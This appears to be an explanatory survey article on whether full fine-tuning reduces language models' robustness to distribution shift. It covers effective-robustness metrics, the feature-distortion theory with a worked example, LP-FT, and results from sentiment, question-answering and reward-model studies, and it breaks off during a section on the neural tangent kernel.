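# Full fine-tuning and the robustness of language models to distribution shift

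## What would it mean for fine-tuning to erode robustness, and how is it measured?

Full fine-tuning is a common way to adapt a pretrained language model to a particular task by training it further on labelled examples, with every weight free to change. Robustness to distribution shift is the degree to which the adapted model stays accurate on text that differs from those examples, such as text from another website or in another language. Many researchers suspect that full fine-tuning reduces this robustness. Pretraining on vast and varied text gives a model broadly useful abilities, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of one kind may overwrite part of them. But much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and researchers use "robustness" to refer to several different measurements.

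Pretraining adjusts a network's weights until it predicts missing or upcoming words well, which requires no human labels. For any input, the network computes a vector of numbers, its *features*, and a last layer, the *head*, turns the features into a prediction. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the whole predictor as

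f(x) = vᵀ g_B(x)

where g_B is the network with weights B and v is the head. Pretraining supplies the starting weights B₀. Full fine-tuning starts from B₀ and moves B and v together. The head is often new and random at the start, since pretraining had no reason to produce a layer for, say, sentiment labels.

Suppose a sentiment classifier is trained on Amazon product reviews to label text positive, neutral or negative, and someone then uses it on tweets. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this case with T5-large, a Google model that takes text as input and generates text as output, so it writes the label as a word and needs no new head. The fine-tuned model correctly labeled 90.94% of held-out Amazon reviews and 49.90% of tweets. The first figure is its in-distribution (ID) accuracy, measured on test data from the same source as the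 training data. The second is its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, measured on the same task with data from a different source. Random guessing among three labels would get about 33%.

Whether fine-tuning erodes robustness depends on what one compares the fine-tuned model with. A fall of 41 points isn't enough to show that fine-tuning did damage, because tweets may be harder to classify, or the people who labelled them may have defined "neutral" differently. It also doesn't show how the model performed before fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues report that comparison for T5-3B, a larger model of the same family. With instructions alone and no training on reviews, it scored 84.55 on Amazon and 34.27 on tweets. After full fine-tuning on the Amazon data, it scored 90.63 and 50.93. Training on product reviews made that model much better on tweets and narrowed the gap between the two test sets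 from about 50 points to about 40.

### Other ways of adapting the same model

Linear probing freezes the pretrained network and trains only the head. LP-FT does linear probing first, then full fine-tuning starting from the probed head. Prompt tuning freezes the model and trains a few vectors placed before the input at the input layer, while prefix tuning places them at every layer. Adapters are small trainable networks inserted between a model's frozen layers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a weight matrix frozen and adds to it the product of two small trainable matrices. Prompt tuning, prefix tuning, adapters and LoRA are called *parameter-efficient fine-tuning* because each trains only a small number of added weights. Weight interpolation averages a fine-tuned model's weights with the pretrained ones. In-context learning puts worked examples in the prompt without changing any weights,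 and zero-shot prompting omits the examples.

### Three claims

Talk of lost robustness tends to run three claims together:

- (a) Full fine-tuning gives lower OOD accuracy than another way of adapting the same pretrained model.
- (b) Full fine-tuning gives lower OOD accuracy than the model's ID accuracy would predict.
- (c) Full fine-tuning makes the model forget other abilities that it had before.

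Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

To test whether fine-tuning lowers OOD accuracy, one adapts a single pretrained model in two ways and compares the results on one OOD test set. The best-known finding of this sort is on images. Across ten distribution shifts, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning averaged 85% ID and 59% OOD, while linear probing averaged 83% ID and 66% OOD. Both methods must start from the same model. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 66.86 on the tweets from instructions alone, 17 points above the fine-tuned T5-large, but these are different models, so the gap doesn't show what fine-tuning did to either.

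Forgetting concerns tasks other than the one the model is fine-tuned on, and researchers usually measure it by running a general test before and after training. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) uses MMLU, a set of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, to test a model before and after fine-tuning on Panasonic industrial data. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average fall of 33.2 percentage points in general capabilities. In the worst of its three nutrition models, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, the rate of acknowledging that a query was not about food fell from 99.6% to 10.7%. That is a serious failure, but it doesn't show how well the same model handles unfamiliar kinds of food queries, which OOD accuracy would measure.

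Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *Industrial-Instruction* describes the retention of general knowledge as "out-of-domain performance", and *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) labels five benchmarks outside its clinical training task "out-of-distribution". Both measure forgetting, because the task has changed and not just the source of the text. The amount of forgetting also varies by ability. *CapTrack* (2026) reports only minor losses in contextual comprehension across all its models, but instruction fine-tuning cut compliance on underspecified requests by 54.9% in a Gemma model. An average over abilities therefore depends heavily on which ones are included.

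Fine-tuning on text can cause OOD loss without much forgetting, or forgetting without OOD loss. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of one task at a time. They compared each fine-tuned model with the original, which got worked examples in its prompt. After training on paraphrase detection or natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), the model beat the original on OOD test sets for the same task. But models trained on classification typically failed when they had to generate text. After training on summarisation or question writing, OOD scores on the same task fell below the original model's, but the models mostly kept their ability to classify. The study used one model and one training set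 per task, so the pattern may not be general, but it is enough to show that neither measurement can stand in for the other.

### Effective robustness

Models that do better ID usually do better OOD as well, so a raw OOD score mixes general skill at the task with resistance to the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops 14 points from the standard test, while the first model's drops only 5. They wanted a measure by which the first model could count as more robust.

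Their answer, *effective robustness*, is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that a trend line predicts for a model with the same ID accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

To get the trend β, one takes a collection of baseline models, plots OOD against ID accuracy, and fits a line. The axes use the logit scale, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Plain percentages squeeze together near 100, where halving the errors may be worth only two or three points, and on the logit scale the relation comes out close to straight. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the line as

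β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where expit undoes the logit, and linear regression supplies the slope w and intercept b. For text, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, fitted the line to fully fine-tuned models, in a study of more than 350 models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line for fully fine-tuned sentiment classifiers predicts 55% accuracy on tweets for a model that gets 80% on Amazon reviews. A classifier adapted in some other way gets 80% on reviews and 60% on tweets, so its effective robustness is 60 − 55 = +5 points. Now suppose another classifier gets 90% on reviews and 70% on tweets. If the line has a slope of 1 on the logit scale, it predicts about 73% on tweets for this classifier. This is because the odds of being right on reviews rise from 4 to 9, and the predicted odds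 on tweets rise in the same proportion, from 1.22 to 2.75. The second classifier's effective robustness is therefore about −3 points, but it is still the better choice for labeling tweets because it is more accurate on them than the first.

If the baseline is a line fitted to the fully fine-tuned models, their effective robustness is about zero on average by construction. Evidence that full fine-tuning does worse than its ID accuracy predicts must then come from models adapted in other ways that lie above the line.

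Effective robustness and OOD accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, followed pretrained image models through fine-tuning and found that effective robustness rose, peaked and then faded, while ID and OOD accuracy kept improving. Whether fine-tuning eroded robustness therefore depends on the measure. On a test built from video frames, Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained image models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, although for the ResNet-50 models the average OOD accuracy was 8.5 points lower than without adversarial training. They therefore also report the difference in OOD accuracy, which they call *relative robustness*, and say an intervention should improve both.

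On text tasks, the relation between ID and OOD scores is not always a straight line. Yuan and colleagues found a straight line for sentiment analysis, a bent one for extractive question answering, and a V shape for natural language inference, where OOD accuracy at first fell as ID accuracy rose. A straight baseline is therefore better supported for sentiment analysis than for inference.

Differences in training data can also distort comparisons of robustness. Shi and colleagues compared image models trained on two datasets, and each group looked more robust when the ID test came from the other group's data. The mismatch lowered the ID score, and with it the OOD score that the line predicted. Controlling for accuracy on both ID test sets at once reduced one apparent advantage from 3.91 points to 0.56. The same problem may affect comparisons between fine-tuned language models and zero-shot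 or in-context ones, which have had little or no exposure to the training set that defines "in-distribution" for the fine-tuned models.

Averaging over test sets can also hide a loss of robustness on some of them. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained models on subsets of different sizes to compare them at equal in-distribution performance. In sentiment analysis, larger BERT models were more robust on average, but less robust when trained on single sentences and tested on paragraph-length film reviews.

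### The text benchmarks

The running example comes from BOSS, a benchmark suite by Yuan and colleagues. Its sentiment task uses Amazon reviews from 29 product categories for training and has three OOD test sets: SemEval, with 20,622 tweets; SST-5, with 1,067 sentences from film reviews; and DynaSent, with 4,320 sentences, some of which people wrote with a model in the loop to make them hard. The T5-large classifier scored 49.90, 75.16 and 47.38 on them. Yuan and colleagues looked for test sets that were unlike the Amazon data and on which a fine-tuned T5-large did badly. They left out Yelp reviews, on which the same classifier scored 89.25. BOSS therefore suggests how much a shift can lower scores, rather than how much shifts usually do. Choosing test sets on which a fine-tuned model did badly may also bias comparisons against fine-tuning.

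The usual training set for question answering is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Each item pairs a Wikipedia passage with a question whose answer is a stretch of the passage, and the F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping words. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated the SQuAD collection procedure on new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, collecting roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions for each. These test sets, called SquadShifts, change the source of the text and very little else. Over 100 models lost an average of 3.8 F1 points on the Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions per set themselves, and lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points respectively. The new passages are barely harder for people, so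 the difficulty of the text explains little of the models' drop.

The MRQA datasets are more varied. In *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) converted 18 question-answering datasets to the SQuAD format, covering material such as biomedical abstracts, school textbooks, trivia and film plots. The datasets differ in their passages, their questions and how the two relate, since some questions were written by people who had not seen the passage. These differences make a drop in a model's score harder to interpret. Miller and colleagues point out that even human scores differ by 10 F1 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, one of the 18.

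In *zero-shot cross-lingual transfer*, the shift is a change of language. Researchers fine-tune a multilingual model on English labels only and test it on the same task in other languages. *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark that covers 40 languages and nine tasks. One task, XQuAD, consists of SQuAD items that professional translators put into ten other languages, so the questions stay the same while the language changes. The model's ability in Thai, for example, comes from pretraining, and the successor benchmark, *XTREME-R* (2021), uses this setting to measure how much multilingual knowledge a pretrained model has. A drop in Thai accuracy after training on English is by definition an OOD loss, and it may also be forgetting.

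## Why would changing every weight hurt accuracy on unfamiliar inputs?

Training on one kind of example changes some of a network's features and leaves others roughly as they were after pretraining. The head adjusts to the changed features, so it gives wrong answers for inputs whose features barely changed. This is the *feature distortion* theory of Kumar and colleagues, the best-known explanation of why full fine-tuning might do worse on out-of-distribution inputs than training the head alone. They proved it for a small linear network and then looked for the same effect in image classifiers. The proof isn't specific to images, but they didn't run any experiments on text.

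### What the gradient leaves alone

The network in the proof has two layers and nothing nonlinear in it. A matrix B turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into a much shorter list of k features, and the head v turns the features into a single number:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The correct answers come from a network of the same form, with ideal values B⋆ and v⋆, and pretraining has already brought the starting matrix B₀ close to B⋆. This assumption is deliberately generous. With features this good, some head on top of B₀ would be nearly right on every input, familiar or not, so a large OOD error must come from the adaptation.

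Fine-tuning lowers the squared error on the training examples by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges v and B in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds their labels, the gradient for B is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

Because of the X at the end, the updates have no effect along any direction u that is orthogonal to every training input. For such a direction, Xu = 0, so the features Bu stay exactly as pretraining left them. If x were a list of word counts and the training set were Amazon reviews, the columns of B for words that never occur in the reviews, such as most hashtags, would not change, while the columns for "refund" and "battery" would.

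This would do no harm if the head could stay fixed. But a new head starts at zero or at random values and has to learn the task while the features change with it. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), the quantity vvᵀ − BBᵀ keeps its initial value throughout training. A large change in the head therefore forces a change in B, and B can change only along the training inputs. The model would be right on unfamiliar inputs only if the head ended up close to v⋆, because the features of those inputs are still the pretrained ones. But a change that large in the head would also have altered the features of the training inputs, and v⋆ would no longer be the right head for those.

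### A worked example

In a simple example, each input is two numbers and the network has a single feature. The true answer is the sum of the two numbers, so the true weights are (1, 1). Pretraining has found the right direction, B = (1, 1)/√2 ≈ (0.707, 0.707), so a head of √2 would recover the true weights. The head starts at 0, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 1.

Linear probing keeps B fixed, so v × 0.707 must equal 1, which gives v = √2. On the unseen input (0, 1), it predicts √2 × 0.707 = 1, which is correct.

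Full fine-tuning changes v and the first entry of B, here b₁. The second entry can't move, because the training input has a zero in that place. Writing e = 1 − vb₁ for the remaining error, the two change at the rates

dv/dt = 2e·b₁ and db₁/dt = 2e·v

Multiplying the first rate by v and the second by b₁ gives the same result, so v² and b₁² grow by equal amounts and v² − |B|² stays at its starting value of −1. Training ends when vb₁ = 1, which happens at v ≈ 0.884 and B ≈ (1.132, 0.707). The network now predicts the training example correctly, but on (0, 1) it predicts 0.884 × 0.707 ≈ 0.62. Training fit the label partly by increasing b₁, the first of the feature's two numbers, and left the second unchanged.

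Stopping early doesn't help. As the head grows from 0 to 0.884, the prediction on (0, 1) rises from 0 to 0.62, so it is most accurate at the end of training. The result depends heavily on the starting head. From v = 1, training ends with a prediction of 0.80. From v = −1, which a random draw could easily produce, b₁ changes sign but the second entry of B doesn't, and the prediction is −0.80. From v = √2, the training error is already zero, so the weights don't change and the prediction stays at 1. This last case is LP-FT, since linear probing finds the head √2.

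### The theorem

For the general linear case, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower limit on the OOD error of full fine-tuning. At every moment of training,

√L_OOD ≥ √σ_min(Σ) × [ (cos θ_max / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

Here L_OOD is the average squared error on OOD inputs, k is the number of features, and w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆ is the vector of true weights. The remaining quantities are:

- φ, the *head alignment error*, where φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|. It is zero when the starting head v₀ equals the ideal one, and usually large when v₀ is zero or random.
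- θ_max, the largest *principal angle* between the directions that the pretrained features respond to and the directions orthogonal to the training data. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to planes and larger subspaces. A cosine above zero means that every pretrained feature responds to something outside the training data, so fine-tuning has something to leave behind.
- ε, the *feature error*, which is at least the distance between B₀ and B⋆ after the best possible rotation of one onto the other.
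- σ_min(Σ), which measures how far the OOD inputs extend in the direction where they extend least. It is above zero only if they reach every direction, including those that the training examples miss. This is the sense in which the shift has to be large.

In the worked example φ is 2, the cosine is 0.707 and ε is 0. With OOD inputs that extend equally far in both directions (Σ equal to the identity matrix), the limit comes to about 0.24, and the actual value at the end of training is 0.38. (The example is one dimension short of the theorem's formal setting, but the numbers fit.)

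The limit holds at every moment of training, so stopping at a different point can't avoid it. Kumar and colleagues subtract ε, even though worse features should mean more error, because the error in the pretrained features and the error from fine-tuning could in principle cancel out. They think this is very unlikely. With poor features, the right-hand side therefore drops below zero and the theorem rules nothing out. The theorem also guarantees errors in only some of the directions outside the training data. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that there are errors in all of them.

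As B₀ approaches B⋆, the OOD error of linear probing becomes vanishingly small relative to that of full fine-tuning. On ID data, full fine-tuning has the lower error under mild conditions. If the pretrained features have any error, no head on top of B₀ fits the training data perfectly, but full fine-tuning can adjust B until one does.

LP-FT should combine the benefits of linear probing and full fine-tuning, because a probed head starts close to v⋆ and fine-tuning should then change the features very little. But the proof for LP-FT covers only perfect pretrained features, where probing alone already makes no errors and the second stage changes nothing, as in the worked example. Kumar and colleagues could not find an upper bound on LP-FT's error for imperfect features, so the evidence that it helps comes from experiments.

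### Ten image shifts

They ran those experiments on ten pairs of ID and OOD image sets. In Living-17, for example, a model learns to recognise bears from pictures of black bears and sloth bears, and the OOD test has brown bears and polar bears. In FMoW, the training images are satellite photographs of North America, and the OOD test images show Africa and Europe. For each data set, every method started from the same pretrained model, and they chose the training settings without using OOD images.

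| OOD test set | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 55.5 | 79.7 | +24.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | +18.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | +17.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | +5.9 |
| FMoW | 32.0 | 36.6 | +4.6 |
| Living-17 | 77.8 | 82.2 | +4.4 |
| STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | +2.7 |
| Entity-30 | 60.7 | 63.2 | +2.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
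| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |
| Average | 59.3 | 66.2 | +6.9 |

Average ID accuracy was 85.1% for full fine-tuning, 82.9% for linear probing and 85.7% for LP-FT. LP-FT also had the highest average OOD accuracy, at 68.9%, but it was not the best on every dataset. On Entity-30 its OOD accuracy was 62.3%, slightly below linear probing but within the noise, and on FMoW its ID accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for full fine-tuning.

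The average gap of seven points comes largely from three of the ten sets, and the median gap is 4.5. On DomainNet, which has the largest gap, full fine-tuning also had lower ID accuracy (84.5 versus 89.4), so that result does not show a tradeoff between ID and OOD accuracy. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 images may have been too small for full fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning did better than probing on two test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were built to reproduce the original data sets as closely as possible. This fits the theory, because such test sets contain few directions that the training data missed. The theory also assumes good pretrained features. Kumar and colleagues tested this condition by repeating the Living-17 experiment with a weaker pretrained model, and full fine-tuning scored 71% OOD, compared with 66% for probing.

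They also tested early stopping by choosing each method's settings and stopping point on the OOD test data itself, which nobody could do in practice. Average accuracy rose to 61.3% for full fine-tuning and 67.1% for probing. Full fine-tuning did better only on FMoW, with 40.2% against 37.1%. The theorem's "at every moment" claim therefore held on most of the data sets, but not all.

### Did the features move as predicted?

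Many explanations could account for better OOD accuracy from probing. If feature distortion is the cause, fine-tuning should also move the features of ID inputs further than those of OOD inputs. Kumar and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance between each image's features before and after training. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. Across five data sets, with both full fine-tuning and LP-FT, ID features moved further in nine of the ten comparisons.

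As the theory predicts, out-of-distribution (OOD) features generally moved less than in-distribution (ID) features, but the difference was smaller than the theory's simple form implies. In the linear model, the features of fully unfamiliar inputs don't move at all. In the real networks, OOD features moved 89% as far as ID features on Living-17, 85% as far on Entity-30 and 77% as far on DomainNet. On FMoW they moved further than the ID features. Real images from a new source evidently share most of their directions with the training images, so any harm from distortion there has to come from fairly small differences in movement.

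The features moved far less under LP-FT than under full fine-tuning, by 0.0011 compared with 0.0188 for the in-distribution images of Living-17. The theory predicts this for a well-initialized head. Some of the difference may be due to smaller learning rates, though, which Kumar and colleagues found worked best for LP-FT.

If accuracy falls because the head starts with poor weights and learns slowly, a head that learns faster should also help. In the worked example, a head that learns ten times faster than the features ends with a prediction of about 0.87 instead of 0.62. On Living-17, the same change raised OOD accuracy from 77.7% to 80.4%. Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights raised it to 80.0%, and LP-FT reached 82.6%.

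That ranking may depend on whether the new task needs only features the model already has. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) studied a small nonlinear network that has to learn one feature it did not get from pretraining. A probe can't add the missing feature, so it compensates by giving the old features the wrong weights. When full fine-tuning starts, those weights have to change again, and the old features change with them. In a simulation with 20 old features, LP-FT did well for the first few passes through the data, but by the end it had damaged the old features about as much as ordinary full fine-tuning. Making the head learn much faster preserved them almost completely. The test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the simulation shows whether features survive but provides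 little evidence about OOD accuracy. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a good starting head is always enough.

### Text models with a new head

The closest match to this set-up in text is a model like BERT, a Google text encoder that needs a new head for each task. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD and on MNLI, a large natural language inference data set. To measure how much the features changed, they took 5,000 words or word pieces, computed how similar each pair was in the original model and in the fine-tuned one, and correlated the two sets of similarities. The correlation was much lower on text from the fine-tuning task than on random Wikipedia sentences, so fine-tuning had changed the features of in-domain text far more.

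This is the selective movement that the theory predicts, and it looks stronger on text than in the image models, although the two measurements aren't directly comparable. Its effect on accuracy is less clear. The Wikipedia sentences had no labels, so nobody could check whether the new head made more mistakes on them. They also resemble BERT's pretraining data, whereas tweets or Reddit posts might not. SQuAD's own passages come from Wikipedia too, so that comparison is partly between two formats, a question paired with a passage and a plain sentence. However, Merchant and colleagues repeated the test with single sentences or questions from the two tasks and saw similar trends.

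Other findings suggest that fine-tuning changes BERT only a little. Merchant and colleagues trained small classifiers to read grammatical information out of the model, and most of the classifiers' scores fell by only 0.5 to 2 points after fine-tuning. Most of the change was in the top few layers. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found that fine-tuning pushes examples with different labels further apart but largely preserves the original spatial arrangement of the data. These results mean that most of the pretrained knowledge is still there, but they don't rule out distortion, because a head can fail on features that have kept their grammatical content.

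A more direct test comes from *reward models*, which are language models that score replies according to human preferences. Developers usually build one by replacing the output layer with a randomly initialised head. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained such heads on Gemma-2B, a small Google model. They compared a version with frozen features to one with tuned features, using two OOD sets of human judgements, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. The scores are the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the same reply as the human judge:

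| Training examples | Features | ID | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

With 8,000 examples, the HHH-Alignment result matches the image experiments, with tuning doing better in distribution and worse out of distribution. On MT-Bench, the tuned and frozen versions tie. With 40,000 examples or more, tuning does better in every comparison. The comparison isn't an exact test of the theory, because the main experiments tuned the features with LoRA and the frozen version had a nonlinear head.

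The quality of the features probably matters more than the amount of data. The amount can't be the whole explanation, since Kumar and colleagues found that probing did better than full fine-tuning on large shifts after training on over a million ImageNet pictures. Fifty times as much data raised the frozen version's ID score by less than two points, to 63.8, where chance is 50. Gemma's features apparently lack much of what this task requires, and the theorem doesn't apply to features like that.

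Yang, Ding and colleagues also kept the original output layer next to the new head and continued training it on text generation, which holds the features close to their original use. With 400,000 examples, this raised the ID score by 1.1 points and the HHH-Alignment score by 6.4. The gain is mainly on OOD data, as one would expect if the method prevents distortion, but it could equally come from less overfitting to accidental patterns in the preference data, which they also list as a benefit.

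### Models that keep their output layer

Most current language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and after fine-tuning they still use the same output layer as in pretraining, not a new head. The T5-large sentiment classifier also works this way, so a randomly initialised head cannot explain its low score on tweets.

Fine-tuning through a prompt uses the existing output layer, which already gives sensible probabilities to words like "positive" and "negative". This reduces the head alignment error, φ, and so weakens the theorem's lower limit on the error. Fine-tuning this way should therefore be more robust than fine-tuning with a new head. But a lower limit near zero doesn't guarantee a low error. If the pretrained output layer is only roughly right for the task, training will still change both the layer and the features, as in the worked example when the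 head started at 1 and the prediction came out at 0.80.

The vanishing gradient is harder to carry over to language models. A layer's weight matrix doesn't change in directions orthogonal to every input the layer received during training. But a few thousand reviews contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, while a layer is only a few thousand numbers wide, so there may be hardly any such directions left beyond the input vectors of words that never occurred. Kumar and colleagues mention one way around this, which they leave to future work. In a common approximation of large networks, d is the number of weights, which is far larger than any training set.

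Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, tested the mechanism on a model with a pretrained output layer. The experiment took Pythia-2.8B, an open model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and trained it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies instead of supplying correct ones. One version trained only the output layer at first, then the whole model, as in LP-FT. The reward rose faster than with ordinary training, but the features moved just as far, and the output layer's weights did not grow the way a new head's do during linear probing. Training the output layer alone barely raised the reward. So the order of training helped for some reason other than the one the theory gives. Reinforcement learning differs from training on labelled examples, and Tomihari did not measure OOD accuracy, but the result suggests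 that the theory's explanation depends on the head being new.

Measurements of feature movement in generative models are harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which studied Google's Gemma models, reports that raw activation vectors remain highly aligned even after substantial fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence against distortion if a model's vectors all point roughly the same way before training, because some of the alignment is then expected anyway. In Pythia-2.8B, Tomihari found an average cosine similarity of 0.61 between the feature vectors of different inputs (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

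A pretrained output layer is not always more robust than a new one. A reward model can do without a new head by computing its score from the probabilities that the language model assigns to a reply. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this design with a dedicated linear head. The two designs can share the same data, loss function and language model. The version with the new head generalised better, especially out of distribution, and the probability-based version was often worse when the wording of the replies shifted. Scoring replies by their probability is an unusual use of an output layer, so this is weak evidence about ordinary classification.

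Fine-tuning can also damage a generative model in a way that doesn't involve the head. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied models that start to get known facts wrong after learning new ones. They traced this mainly to interference between overlapping representations, and found that forgetting grows with the overlap between the new facts and the stored ones. This is close to the reverse of feature distortion. In Kumar and colleagues' model, accuracy falls on inputs that share nothing with the training data, because their features don't change, whereas here the model forgets the facts most like the training data, because training changes their representations too. A better starting head would not prevent that, but self-distillation, which trains the model to keep its output probabilities close to what they were before,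 did help.

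## Does training the output layer first help on text?

Training the output layer first seems to help text models only slightly, if at all. On images, LP-FT had the best average accuracy both ID and OOD. The fullest test on text is *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024), which adapted RoBERTa-base, a text encoder from Facebook with about 125 million weights. Like BERT, RoBERTa needs a new head for each task, so the feature distortion theory ought to apply.

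### Reviews, tweets and film sentences

They trained RoBERTa on the Amazon reviews in BOSS, the benchmark behind the running sentiment example, and tested it on the three OOD sets. Besides probing, full fine-tuning and LP-FT, they tried LoRA, both from a random head and from a probed one. The scores are percentages, with the standard deviation over five runs:

| Test set | Probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | LoRA | Probing, then LoRA |
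|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (ID) | 83.04 ± 0.01 | 88.66 ± 1.62 | 88.89 ± 1.02 | 86.05 ± 2.16 | 88.17 ± 1.97 |
| DynaSent | 42.69 ± 0.05 | 44.33 ± 1.11 | 45.41 ± 0.80 | 46.70 ± 1.68 | 43.37 ± 1.50 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 50.04 ± 0.01 | 52.20 ± 1.82 | 51.96 ± 2.72 | 55.29 ± 2.93 | 48.84 ± 3.20 |
| SST-5 (film) | 56.81 ± 0.11 | 72.52 ± 1.28 | 73.78 ± 1.05 | 72.88 ± 1.84 | 72.31 ± 1.30 |

Probing did worse than full fine-tuning on all three OOD sets, by 1.6 points on DynaSent, 2.2 on tweets and 15.7 on film reviews. On images, probing was ahead by seven points on average. The theorem behind the image results assumes good pretrained features, and RoBERTa's don't seem good enough for this task, since probing is 5.6 points behind even on Amazon reviews. Kumar and colleagues saw the same reversal on images when they used a weaker pretrained model. So the BOSS result doesn't contradict the theorem,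 but freezing the features in expectation of a large shift would have produced a worse classifier.

LP-FT did better than full fine-tuning by 1.1 points on DynaSent and 1.3 on film reviews, and worse by 0.2 on tweets. Neither gain is larger than the standard deviation of full fine-tuning on that test set. With five runs per method, both gains are less than two standard errors, so a repeat of the experiment could easily show no gain. These results don't support Tomihari and Sato's conclusion that LP-FT is more robust than full fine-tuning to distribution shift.

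The two versions of the paper also give different dataset sizes. The first version lists 3,000 training reviews and 1,000 examples in each test set, while the published version lists 27,000 training reviews and the full BOSS test sets. The accuracy tables are identical, so one of these descriptions presumably doesn't match the runs reported. If each test set did have 1,000 examples, sampling would add an error of about 1.6 points to any score near 50%, though less to a difference between two methods tested on the same examples.

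Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) covered more tasks in a second study, *GLUE-X*. They trained models on the tasks of GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and evaluated them on 15 OOD datasets. For sentiment, for example, they trained on sentences from film reviews and tested on data from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian shopping site Flipkart. They compared probing, full fine-tuning and LP-FT, and concluded that LP-FT "can slightly improve the OOD performance" relative to full fine-tuning. The two studies therefore agree that any benefit is small.

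The evidence that LP-FT helps on ID data is a little stronger. On eight tasks from GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, Tomihari and Sato found that LP-FT scored higher than full fine-tuning on five, lower on two and the same on one. The clearest gain was on SST-2, a film-review task, where accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.5% with standard deviations of about 0.3 points. The largest gain, 3.2 points on CB, amounts to fewer than two of that task's 57 test questions.

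Probing first also made LoRA more reliable. Starting from a random head, LoRA scored 50.92% on SST-2 and 68.38% on the paraphrase task MRPC, with a standard deviation of zero on both, which suggests that the model gave every input the same label. Starting from a probed head, it scored 94.22% and 87.79%. When training runs keep failing, this reliability may be a better reason to probe first than a possible gain in robustness.

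### The neural tangent kernel

Tomihari and Sato studied why LP-FT changes the features so little in a network far more complicated than the theorem's two-layer network. They used the *neural tangent kernel*, which describes how training on one example affects the model's output on another.

A training step on an Amazon review changes the model's weights slightly. Whether this also changes its prediction for a tweet depends on whether the weights that matter for the review also matter for the tweet. The kernel is the sum, over all weights, of the sensitivity of the review's output to each weight times the sensitivity of the tweet's output to the same weight. A value of zero means the step does not change the tweet's prediction, and a large value means the prediction changes a lot.

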